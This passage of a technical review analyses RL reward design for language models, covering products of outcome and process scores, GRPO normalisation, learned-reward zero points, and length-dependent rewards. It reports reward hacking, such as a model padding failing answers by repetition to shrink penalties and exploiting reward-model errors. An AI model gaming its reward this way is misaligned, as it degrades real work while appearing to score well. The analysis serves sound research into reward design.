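The untrained model is further evidence of this, scoring 0.897 in China and 0.774 in the United States, both above the product-trained model's 0.711 on profits and 0.578 on losses. So training on the product probably made the reasoning worse, even though the process score was part of the reward. Some of this decline may be unrelated to penalties, because the product also lets a high return make up for weak reasoning. A pick that gains 8% with q = 0.5 gets a reward of 4, while one that gains 3% with q = 0.9 gets only 2.7. But the asymmetric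 rule also rewards the first pick more, by 8 to 4.2, and the model trained on it did not become careless.

The product-trained model was still far from a process score of 0, which is optimal when even careful work loses on average. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step rather than waiting for the results to settle, so the scores might have fallen further with more training. They might also have recovered, if the average return in training was positive and the early decline was a by-product of optimizing for returns. The paper reports neither the average training return nor how the process score changed during training.

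The comparison is also small. The paper reports only four average process scores and four hallucination rates, without the number of attempts or any measure of spread, and gives no returns for the product-trained model. The test period has about 80 trading days, enough for only eight non-overlapping ten-day windows. All attempts on the same day share the same market, so even thousands of them would contain little independent information about what happens when a model loses money.

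More random seeds would not solve this. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 18 studies of trading with language models and stress that repeated runs measure random variation between runs, not how a method performs in other market conditions. Short tests are common in the field. Eight of the ten studies with real prices and usable dates had no continuous test as long as a year. The Chinese index rose 17.91% during the four months Sun and colleagues used, and they acknowledge not having tested their method in a falling market.

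There is therefore fairly good evidence that the signed product led to worse reasoning than a rule that also rewards quality after losses, but only weak evidence that the model recognised losing trades and reasoned worse on those in particular.

### A side effect on risk

The asymmetric rule has a side effect that is easier to see when its two cases are combined into one formula:

R = 1.25r + |r|(q − 0.75)

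For a gain, |r| equals r, and the formula becomes r(0.5 + q). For a loss, |r| equals −r, and the formula becomes r(2 − q). The derivative with respect to quality q is |r| in both cases. Better reasoning therefore increases the reward for both gains and losses, and the increase is larger when the stock moves more in either direction.

But |r| also measures the size of the swing. When q is above 0.75, the second part of the formula is positive and grows with |r|, so the rule rewards the model for picking stocks that move more. Suppose the model reasons perfectly and can choose between a steady stock, which gains or loses 2% with equal probability, and a volatile one, which gains or loses 8% with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 0. The asymmetric rule counts gains 1.5 times and losses once, so the average reward is 0.5 for the steady stock and 2 for the volatile one. The rule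 can even favor a volatile stock that loses money on average. One that gains 7% or loses 9% with equal probability has an expected return of −1%, but its average reward is 0.75, more than the steady stock's.

Below a process score of 0.75, the incentive reverses because losses have the larger multiplier. The trained model's average process score in China was about 0.975, well above that level. At that score, an extra percentage point of average swing raises the expected reward as much as an extra 0.18 percentage points of expected return.

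*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) discusses a function of the same shape, which multiplies gains by 1 − κ and losses by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. If κ is negative, the function is steeper for gains than for losses and makes the learner risk-seeking. The paper applies such functions to prediction errors, the differences between results and what the learner expected, whereas the asymmetric rule multiplies the return itself. Apart from a constant factor of 1.25, the rule corresponds to κ = −0.2 for perfect reasoning and κ = 0.6 for a process score of 0.

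Sun and colleagues instead defend the rule as a way to reduce noise. They argue that it halves the reward for a lucky gain with ungrounded reasoning, so that gain contributes a quarter of the usual variance to the updates. Their calculation covers only gains, and the multiplier for a loss with equally ungrounded reasoning is 2, which quadruples the variance.

GRPO may weaken the preference for risk. Suppose seven attempts in a group score 0 and the eighth picks a volatile stock. Because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the eighth attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 if it wins and −2.6 if it loses, regardless of the size of the swing. The extra reward for volatility therefore disappears in this group, though some of it remains in groups with more varied returns.

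The paper's only direct figures on losses are maximum drawdowns, the largest falls in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low. Here they are with their standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Model | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.84 ± 1.19 | 5.06 ± 0.85 |
| Return only | 10.86 ± 0.11 | 5.61 ± 0.38 |
| Sum | 11.97 ± 0.35 | 5.88 ± 0.54 |
| Asymmetric | 12.04 ± 0.13 | 5.40 ± 0.82 |

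In China, the asymmetric rule had the largest drawdown, which is consistent with a reward that favours swings, but the sum, which doesn't reward swings, had almost the same drawdown. In the United States, the asymmetric rule had the smallest drawdown of the three trained models. Return divided by Sharpe ratio, a rough index of volatility, was 12.4 in China for both the return-only and the asymmetric model, so there is no sign of extra risk there either.

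These figures can't show whether the side effect occurred, because they come from a different portfolio than the ones that earned the rewards. In training, each attempt was rewarded based on the return on its own few stocks. For the tests, Sun and colleagues combined the picks from all the investment styles and spread the purchases over ten days, which would average out much of the extra volatility in single attempts. The drawdowns also include movements of the whole market, which the training reward removed by subtracting the index. A direct test would compare the average absolute value of r for single attempts under each reward.

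## Where zero lies: coding failure, learned scores and group normalisation

Sun and colleagues counted a stock pick as a loss unless it beat the market index by enough to cover trading costs. Had they used the plain return, a stock that rose 2% while the index rose 3% would have counted as a gain. For a model trained on returns alone, GRPO would have produced the same updates either way. All the attempts in a group concern the same day, so subtracting the index and the costs lowers every reward and the group mean by the same amount. For a model trained on the plain product, better reasoning about that stock would raise the reward if the plain return were used, but lower it if the index and costs were subtracted.

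### Why the zero point usually makes no difference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, trained language models to imitate people browsing an online shop. They gave badly formatted responses a reward of 0, and an appendix considers whether a negative reward would have worked differently. Suppose a developer replaces every reward rᵢ in a group with αrᵢ + β, where α is positive. If the old rewards had mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new ones have mean αμ + β and standard deviation ασ, since adding a constant moves the rewards without spreading them out. The new advantage is

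A′ᵢ = [(αrᵢ + β) − (αμ + β)] / (ασ) = (rᵢ − μ) / σ = Aᵢ

so nothing has changed. Recoding failure from 0 to −1 while success stays at 1 is the case α = 2, β = −1. With one success and three failures, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 under one coding and 1, −1, −1, −1 under the other. Both give the success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

The advantages in such a group depend only on p, the share of correct attempts. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives them as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an incorrect one. In a group of eight, these come to 2.65 and −0.38 with one correct attempt, and 0.38 and −2.65 with seven. Lowering the failure score from −1 to −10 therefore does not change the advantages, so it does not discourage mistakes more strongly.

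Zhang and colleagues conclude that how failure is coded doesn't matter as long as the ranking of the rewards is preserved. That holds when there are only two reward values. With three, the advantages also depend on the spacing between rewards. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the middle attempt an advantage of 0, while 1, 0.9 and 0 give it about 0.59. *Shop-R1*'s own reward has more than two values. Apart from a small term for the model's confidence, a badly formatted response earns 0, a well-formatted one earns 0.5, and one that also names the right type of action earns at least 0.8. Lowering only the reward for bad formatting to −1 would therefore change the advantages.

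The proof also concerns one reward per attempt. When an agent collects a reward at every step, adding a constant to each reward can change what it learns. The agent gains by ending the episode early if every reward is negative, and by prolonging it if every reward is positive. Zhang and colleagues mention this concern and show that it does not arise in their setting.

Some setups, such as the one in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Adding the same constant to every reward still leaves the advantages unchanged, but doubling every reward doubles every advantage.

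### A fee on quality

None of this protects a product, because the developer recodes failure before multiplying. Let r be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The recoded outcome is 2r − 1, and multiplying it by the process score gives

(2r − 1)q = 2rq − q

The term 2rq is twice the product with failures coded as 0, so it rewards quality only when an attempt succeeds. If this term were used alone, GRPO's normalisation would remove the factor of 2. The remaining term, −q, subtracts the quality score from the reward of every attempt, which leaves a total of q for a success and −q for a failure.

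Subtracting a constant from the finished product would have been harmless, since every attempt would have lost the same amount. Here the constant is subtracted from one factor before the multiplication, so the amount lost differs between attempts.

For a success score of a and a failure score of −b, the product is (a + b)rq − bq. Dividing by a + b, which GRPO would do anyway, leaves

rq − [b/(a + b)]q

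Each unit of quality adds 1 to the reward if the attempt succeeds and subtracts b/(a + b) whether or not it succeeds. Raising quality therefore increases the expected reward only if the probability of success exceeds b/(a + b), which is the threshold success rate derived earlier.

Adding a positive constant k to every process score makes correctness count for more but doesn't change the incentive on quality, because it only adds k times the outcome reward (r(q + k) = rq + kr). A process score that can fall below zero causes a further problem. If q runs from −1 to 1, as it could if a developer averaged the usual step labels, a wrong answer with entirely wrong reasoning earns (−1) × (−1) = 1, the same reward as a flawless solution.

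Developers can also reintroduce the larger penalty for careful failures by accident. Suppose failures score 0, but the training code multiplies the advantage by the process score instead of multiplying the reward. In a group with one success and three failures, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Multiplying by the process score changes this to −0.52 for a careful failure with q = 0.9 and −0.12 for a careless one with q = 0.2, so the update discourages the careful failure more strongly.

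### When every attempt fails

The penalty for good process is easiest to see in an all-fail group, where no successes offset it. Suppose four failed attempts have process scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If failure counts as −1, the products are −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.112. The table gives the resulting advantages alongside those for three other failure scores.

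| Process score | Failure = −1 | Failure = −0.01 | Failure = 0 | Failure = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |

With failure at −1, the update pushes towards the worst attempt with an advantage of 1.34, compared with 1 for a correct answer in a group where half the attempts are correct. The advantages would be exactly the same if the process scores were as close as 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation however small it is. In a group like that, the differences between scores may be mostly judge error, and the model would learn from that noise as strongly as from real differences in quality.

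Making the penalty smaller doesn't help in these groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale. A failure score of −0.01 has the same effect as −1, a score of exactly 0 has no effect, and a score of 0.01 reverses the effect. Without the division, the effect would shrink with the penalty. The most careful attempt would have an advantage of −0.15 with failure at −1 and −0.0015 with failure at −0.01.

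All-fail groups are common on hard prompts. If each of eight attempts independently has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. If the chance is 5%, all eight fail 66% of the time.

Some training methods discard these groups. Liu and colleagues use one called DAPO, which keeps a group only if it contains both correct and incorrect responses. Filtering on correctness in this way would remove the example in the table, but the fee would remain in the mixed groups. Consider one success and three failures:

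| Attempt | q | Product, failure = −1 | Advantage | Advantage if failure = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.81 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.22 | −0.58 |

The careless failure has a positive advantage, so training would make a wrong answer with almost worthless reasoning more common, even though the same group contains a correct and careful solution.

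### Sums and products under group normalisation

Two propositions in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* explain these numbers. The paper states them for response length, but the algebra is the same for any second score. For the sum r + wq, the advantage is

A = [(r − r̄) + w(q − q̄)] / √(σᵣ² + w²σ_q² + 2w·cov(r, q))

where bars denote group averages and σᵣ and σ_q are the standard deviations of the two scores. The proof only subtracts the mean, r̄ + wq̄, and applies the usual formula for the variance of a sum. Quality enters the numerator with the fixed weight w, whatever the outcome was. The paper's objection to sums is that quality can therefore affect the update even when the outcomes in the group carry no information.

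In an all-fail group, every r equals r̄, so the outcome terms vanish, w cancels between numerator and denominator, and the advantage is (q − q̄)/σ_q. A developer who sets w to 0.001 to keep quality a minor consideration therefore gets the same advantages in these groups as one who sets it to 1. For the four failures in the first table, the sum gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the signed product gives the same values with the signs reversed.

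The proposition on products is the three-part split introduced earlier, divided by the standard deviation of rq:

A = [r(q − q̄) + q̄(r − r̄) − cov(r, q)] / √Var(rq)

The formula follows from writing q as q̄ + (q − q̄), multiplying by r, and subtracting the mean of the product, which is r̄q̄ + cov(r, q). In the numerator, the choice of zero point affects only the term r(q − q̄). If a developer subtracts a constant c from every outcome, r − r̄ and the covariance stay the same, but r(q − q̄) drops by c(q − q̄). This is the same penalty on quality as before, now measured relative to the group mean.

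The paper concludes that the second score has more influence on better attempts, but this relies on r lying between 0 and 1. The careless failure in the mixed group has r = −1, so r(q − q̄) is −1 × (0.1 − 0.65) = 0.55. The penalty for being wrong, q̄(r − r̄), is only −0.325, and subtracting the covariance takes off another 0.075. The total is 0.15, which becomes the positive advantage of 0.22.

Even when outcome rewards lie between 0 and 1, the conclusion holds only if they vary within the group. If every attempt has an outcome reward of 0.1, the numerator and the standard deviation are both a tenth of what they would be at 1, so the second score has its full influence. The paper also says that multiplication extends naturally to arbitrary reward scales. This is true of changing the unit, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, but moving the zero point can reverse the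 incentive.

### Learned scores have no natural zero

A developer who checks answers with a program can simply code failure as 0. With a reward model, nobody chooses the zero, and the training data don't determine it. Reward models usually fit people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets

probability that people prefer response A to response B = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If two responses score 3 and 1, the model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and the same is true if they score −1 and −3. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming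 and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

GRPO removes such a constant when it subtracts the group mean, so the arbitrary zero does no harm if the learned score is the whole reward or is added to another score. If the two scores are multiplied, the position of zero can determine whether training favours high or low values of the other score. Suppose a developer wants concise answers and multiplies the learned score by 0.9 for a short answer and 0.6 for a long one. If two answers of different lengths both score 1, the short one earns 0.9 and the long one 0.6, as intended. If both score −2, the short one earns −1.8 and the long one −1.2, so training favours the long answer.

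The score of −2 doesn't show that these answers are bad, because another reward model could add 3 to every score on that prompt and fit people's choices equally well. With those scores, the product would favour the short answer. Weng and colleagues likewise note that absolute reward values need not mean the same thing on different prompts or from different sources of reward. A product of this kind could therefore reward brevity on one prompt and padding on the next for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

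Standardising the scores across the whole training set makes this more likely, because subtracting the overall average puts many scores below zero but keeps the differences between prompts.

### A sigmoid relative to a reference answer

One remedy is to compare each response with a reference answer to the same prompt. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score with

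R = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The arbitrary constant is in both scores, so it cancels in the subtraction. The sigmoid then makes the result positive, and the result has a meaning: it is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the response to the reference.

If a response scores 1 and its reference scores 2, R is σ(−1), or about 0.27. R is the same if the response scores −2 and its reference scores −1. Multiplying R by 0.9 for a short answer and 0.6 for a long one gives 0.24 and 0.16 on both prompts, so the short answer now gets the higher reward on both.

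Subtracting the reference is not enough by itself, since responses worse than the reference would still have negative scores. The choice of curve matters for the same reason. Fu and colleagues also tested the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1. The two are related by

tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1

Used as the only reward, tanh(x) gives the same GRPO advantages as σ(2x), because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 and group normalisation removes the scaling and the shift. Once a developer multiplies the reward by a process score, the −1 becomes a penalty that grows with quality, just as it did when failure changed from 0 to −1.

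Fu and colleagues designed the sigmoid reward to solve two other problems. A model trained on raw scores can reach very high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, and large rewards make it hard for PPO's second network to learn a baseline. A sigmoid limits both effects because it flattens out at high scores. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and used an AI judge, correcting for length, to compare its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The trained model won 0.1% of the comparisons after training on raw scores and 70.8% after training with the sigmoid reward. After training on scores standardised with a running mean and standard deviation, it won 0.03%.

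These large differences show that the transformation works as a reward on its own, but none of the experiments multiplied it by a second score. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which has no second network to destabilise. The case for using the sigmoid in a product is therefore mainly algebraic.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* applies the same sigmoid to learned scores before multiplying them by its length factor, citing training stability. Weng and colleagues, who used that method as a baseline, state a more basic requirement. The method's rewards must not be negative, because otherwise the length factor may push in the wrong direction.

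The sigmoid compresses differences between good responses, which is a drawback when its output is multiplied by another score. Suppose two responses score 3 and 5 points above the reference, and their second scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The sigmoid turns the 3 and 5 into 0.95 and 0.99, so the products are 0.86 and 0.79, and the response with the clearly lower reward-model score ranks first. Weng and colleagues reduce this compression by halving the difference from the reference before applying the sigmoid. The products are then 0.736 and 0.739, so the response with the higher reward-model score narrowly ranks first.

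They also use the group's median score as the reference, which saves generating a separate answer. But the median response then always gets 0.5, however good or bad the group is. One argument for multiplying was that the second score would lose influence when all the responses are poor. That no longer happens, although the second score keeps its intended direction.

### Summed log-sigmoids

An earlier proposal avoids multiplying the scores directly. Wang and colleagues wanted to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each property. They call a response good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference response on that property. For each property they take the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, and they add the results:

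R = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response is good on both properties, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

Their example compares two responses. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property. The other has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. Relative to their references, the raw scores add up to 4.39 for both responses because the excellent score compensates for the poor one, so training on the raw sum would not favour either. The probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and about 0.45. With a weight of 1 on the penalty for drifting from the original model, training on the log-sigmoids therefore favours the balanced response by a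 factor of about 1.8.

A log-sigmoid is always negative, but a better score on either property still raises the reward because the derivative of log σ(x), 1 − σ(x), is always positive. Penalty evasion arises only when a negative number multiplies the process score, so negative rewards are harmless in themselves. The derivative is also larger at lower scores, which favours improving the weaker property. When the chance of beating the reference is 45%, a small improvement in the score raises the reward 55 times as much as when it is 99%.

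Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as expected, because their training objective also ignores a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference, which treats a raw score of 0 as the standard on every prompt, made the model worse than training on raw scores did. Performance improved only when they combined the steps. This is direct evidence that a learned score's arbitrary zero can do harm when a developer does more than shift or rescale the score, although the experiment applied a log-sigmoid and did not multiply rewards by scores.

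The developer still has to choose a reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness on its own, they estimated the 85th percentile of scores from the original model on each prompt. When they combined the two properties, the references set the balance between them, as weights do in an ordinary sum. A lower reference for one property is easier to meet, so training concentrates on the other.

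The evidence for log-sigmoids as a reward is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that log-sigmoids beat raw scores however far the model had drifted from its starting point. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained with log-sigmoids won 47.6% of the length-corrected comparisons, far more than one trained with raw scores but below the 50% that would match the original model. Unlike the plain sigmoid, a log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still produce a very large negative reward. Fu and colleagues used a single reward model, so their result has no bearing on the logical AND.

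The independence assumption could fail when two learned scores share blind spots. It is easier to meet when a program checks the answer, because correctness is then fixed once the response is known. But a wrong answer then has a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the developer has to substitute a small positive number. If that number is 0.01, a careful failure with q = 0.9 scores −4.7 and a careless one with q = 0.2 scores −6.2. In a group where every response fails, the substituted number cancels, and GRPO pushes at full strength towards the most careful failure, as it does when the reward is a sum of the two scores.

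## Response length as a factor that dilutes penalties

A judge decides the process score, but the model controls how long its response is. If a training method multiplies a negative signal by a factor that shrinks as the response grows, the model can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. This is an unintended effect of the original version of GRPO. Some rewards are designed to have this effect so that models think longer about problems they are failing.

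### Division by length in the GRPO loss

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage A. The original loss then averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the responses in the group. Each token of a response of length L therefore has a weight proportional to

A / L

In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing this by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.00116 in a 500-token answer and −0.00029, a quarter as much, in a 2,000-token answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length pushes models toward short right answers and long wrong ones.

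A/L is a signed product in which the advantage A replaces the outcome reward and 1/L replaces the process score. But the multiplication happens in the loss, after GRPO has turned the rewards into advantages, so two wrong answers of different lengths still earn the same reward. Scoring failures as 0 instead of a negative number therefore doesn't stop length from diluting the penalty, because a wrong answer in a group with a right one has a negative advantage either way. In groups where every answer fails, a signed product of outcome and process score acts with nothing to offset it, but A/L causes no length bias there if the reward depends only on correctness, because all the advantages are zero.

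The advantages in a group also sum to zero, which limits the bias. If nothing in a response predicted whether it would turn out right, the pushes towards short right answers and long wrong ones would cancel on average. The bias arises only if the model can detect partway through a response that its solution is probably going wrong. From that point the expected advantage is negative, and a longer response dilutes the penalty more. Detecting in advance that a prompt is hard is not enough, because the group mean already accounts for the prompt's difficulty.

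### Evidence for the bias, and the correction

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer responses during training. Liu and colleagues suspected that the loss was partly responsible for this growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, and also drops the division by the group's standard deviation.

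They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each version of the loss, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Responses grew under both versions as the reward rose. With the original loss, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but the correction limited this growth. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were also substantially shorter with the correction, although the paper shows this only in a plot. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

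Liu and colleagues report response lengths for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right answers 4,965. The model it was trained from already had a similar gap, with 1,039 characters for wrong answers and 621 for right ones, so the gap alone doesn't show the predicted bias. Training lengthened both kinds about eightfold. If the loss had mainly lengthened wrong answers, the ratio of wrong-answer length to right-answer length should have risen, but it went from 1.67 to 1.65. The averages leave out responses that hit the length limit, which could hide some very long failures. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to harder questions, which need longer responses and produce more errors.

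"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations it checked, even though PPO's definition does not include it. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried the division over from pretraining, where every text is packed to the same length and dividing by it does not change the texts' relative weights.

Later papers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that accepts or discards updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO's averaging made training unstable on one small base model, whose wrong answers became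 much longer than its right ones. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to reason by training on another model's outputs. That model's responses to the same prompt varied less in length, so the weights 1/L varied less too.

Other evidence is indirect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone. It repeated the comparison with the corrected loss, and its conclusions about performance did not change.

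The correction has nonetheless entered general use. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) includes Dr. GRPO in a toolbox of GRPO variants for practitioners. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which is as much a choice of objective as the correction of an error. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation amounts to pursuing a different objective, which puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest prompts.

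### A reward that forgives long failures

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, deliberately built a similar incentive into the reward. They had trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 for each right answer. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and accuracy then collapsed. Their remedy, the cosine reward, depends on both length and correctness. It rewards short right answers more than long ones, to save computation, and penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, so that the model keeps thinking when it is unlikely to be right.

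The reward uses a brevity factor that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the length L approaches the limit:

s = ½[1 + cos(πL / L_max)]

With the paper's main settings, a right answer scores 1 + s, a wrong answer scores −10s, and a response that reaches the length limit scores −10. The formula printed in the paper swaps the two ends of each range, but the intended order is clear from the stated settings.

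| Share of the limit used | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For wrong answers this is a signed product, with an outcome of −10 and brevity as the second factor. If extra text has no effect on the chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 + s) − 10(1 − p)s = p + (11p − 10)s

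A longer response has a smaller s, so padding raises the expected reward whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91%. This is the signed product's threshold b/(a + b), with a = 1 and b = 10. Yeo and colleagues started from a model that solved only about half the problems in a standard test set, so the reward favoured longer responses on most problems that were not easy.

Responses also grew longer as the reward for right answers fell relative to the penalty, which the paper interprets as a kind of learned risk aversion. With the settings above, an immediate answer has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. If a short right answer earned 10 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%.

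The cosine reward stabilised both length and accuracy and improved results on the test sets. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of trying to solve them. It also explored fewer alternatives, judging by how often it wrote the word "alternatively". Both the pressure towards longer responses and the repetition were greater when training accuracy was low, as the formula predicts.

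This is close to penalty evasion. On questions it was likely to fail, the model learned to shrink the penalty simply by repeating itself, and its work got worse. The evidence is mostly qualitative, though, because the paper does not measure repetition separately for easy and hard questions. Some of the lengthening would probably have happened anyway, as it did under the plain reward. Yeo and colleagues also trained with OpenRLHF, one of the five PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues found divide the loss by response length. Long wrong answers may therefore have received both a smaller penalty in the reward and a smaller weight per token in the loss.

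The remedy was a separate penalty for repetition. The training code finds any sequence of 40 tokens that has already occurred in the response and subtracts 0.05 for each token in the repeat. A repeated passage of 200 tokens therefore receives a penalty of 10, equal to the largest reduction a longer response can gain. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, and on three of the four tests the model scored highest when the penalty faded slowly for earlier tokens. On the MATH-500 test, the model scored 58.0% with slow fading, 57.8% with faster fading and 55.7% with no fading, compared with 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

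Responses became shorter and test results improved with the repetition penalty. But the penalty catches only exact repetition, so a model could still pad its answers by restating the same idea in new words. Length alone does not show whether a response is padded. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model trained with a cosine reward, wrote gradually longer responses, which its developers took as a sign of more thorough reasoning.

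### GR³

Most developers now have the opposite problem and want shorter responses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, whose algebra for sums and products appeared earlier, proposes a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

R = r × 1 / (1 + αL / L̄)

L̄ is the average length in the group, and α sets how strongly length affects the reward. At the paper's α of 0.33 for mathematics, a correct answer with a reward of 1 is scaled to 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. Because length is measured against the group's average, responses to hard problems can be longer than responses to easy ones without a lower reward.

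The paper contrasts this with adding a length term to the reward. At every weight tested, the added term made the model shorten its responses rapidly while its task reward fell sharply, because short responses earned more reward whether or not the answer was right. *EFRame* (2025) avoids such extra terms where possible, because they dominate the training signal in groups where correctness doesn't vary.

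On AIME, an American mathematics competition, models trained with GR³ gave shorter responses and scored somewhat higher than models trained with plain GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Model size and test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 30.0 (16,531) | 39.6 (13,054) | 45.2 (8,381) |
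| 1.5 billion, AIME 2025 | 23.6 (15,799) | 31.4 (12,985) | 32.8 (8,137) |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |

Responses are 28% to 37% shorter than with GRPO. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because each year's test has only 30 problems and a difference of three percentage points is about one problem. The paper suggests that shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but it does not test this explanation separately.

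These experiments scored wrong answers as 0, so the length factor had no effect on those scores. Negative scores would reverse the factor's effect and reward padding, so GR³ needs nonnegative rewards.

### Reversed advantages

When rewards are non-negative, the length factor never favors a longer response, but it can still outweigh the difference in quality. Suppose seven of eight attempts are right. Six of the right answers and the wrong one have 900 tokens each, and the last right answer has 1,700. On correctness alone, that long right answer has an advantage of 0.38. With GR³ at α = 0.33, its reward is 0.64, just below the group mean of 0.66, so its advantage becomes about −0.07 and training makes this right answer less likely.

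*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proves that some reversals of this kind are unavoidable when nearly every answer in a group is right, however small α is. Its method therefore protects only a typical good response, defined as one with the group's best reward and average length. In a short calibration phase, it chooses the largest α at which such a response almost always has an advantage of at least zero. It also discards groups in which every answer has the maximum reward.

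Graded rewards make reversals much more common, because the responses in a group often differ only slightly in quality. For example, if a 1,500-token answer has a reward of 0.80 and a 500-token answer has a reward of 0.75, then with α = 0.3 the rewards become 0.55 and 0.65, and the advantages swap signs. If the original rewards were 1 and 0, they would become 0.69 and 0, with no reversal.

Weng and colleagues counted how many advantages changed sign when they applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to stored attempts from training runs with three sources of graded rewards. They then repeated the count after converting the same scores to ones and zeros in four ways, such as giving 1 to the top half of each group.

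| Source of rewards | Reversed, graded | Reversed, binary |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Judge with a rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge giving one overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Both counts used the same responses with the same lengths, so the difference comes entirely from how finely the rewards distinguish the responses. No reward was negative, so none of these reversals is penalty evasion. The reversals are also not necessarily all mistakes, because a developer might prefer a short answer to a long one that is only slightly better.

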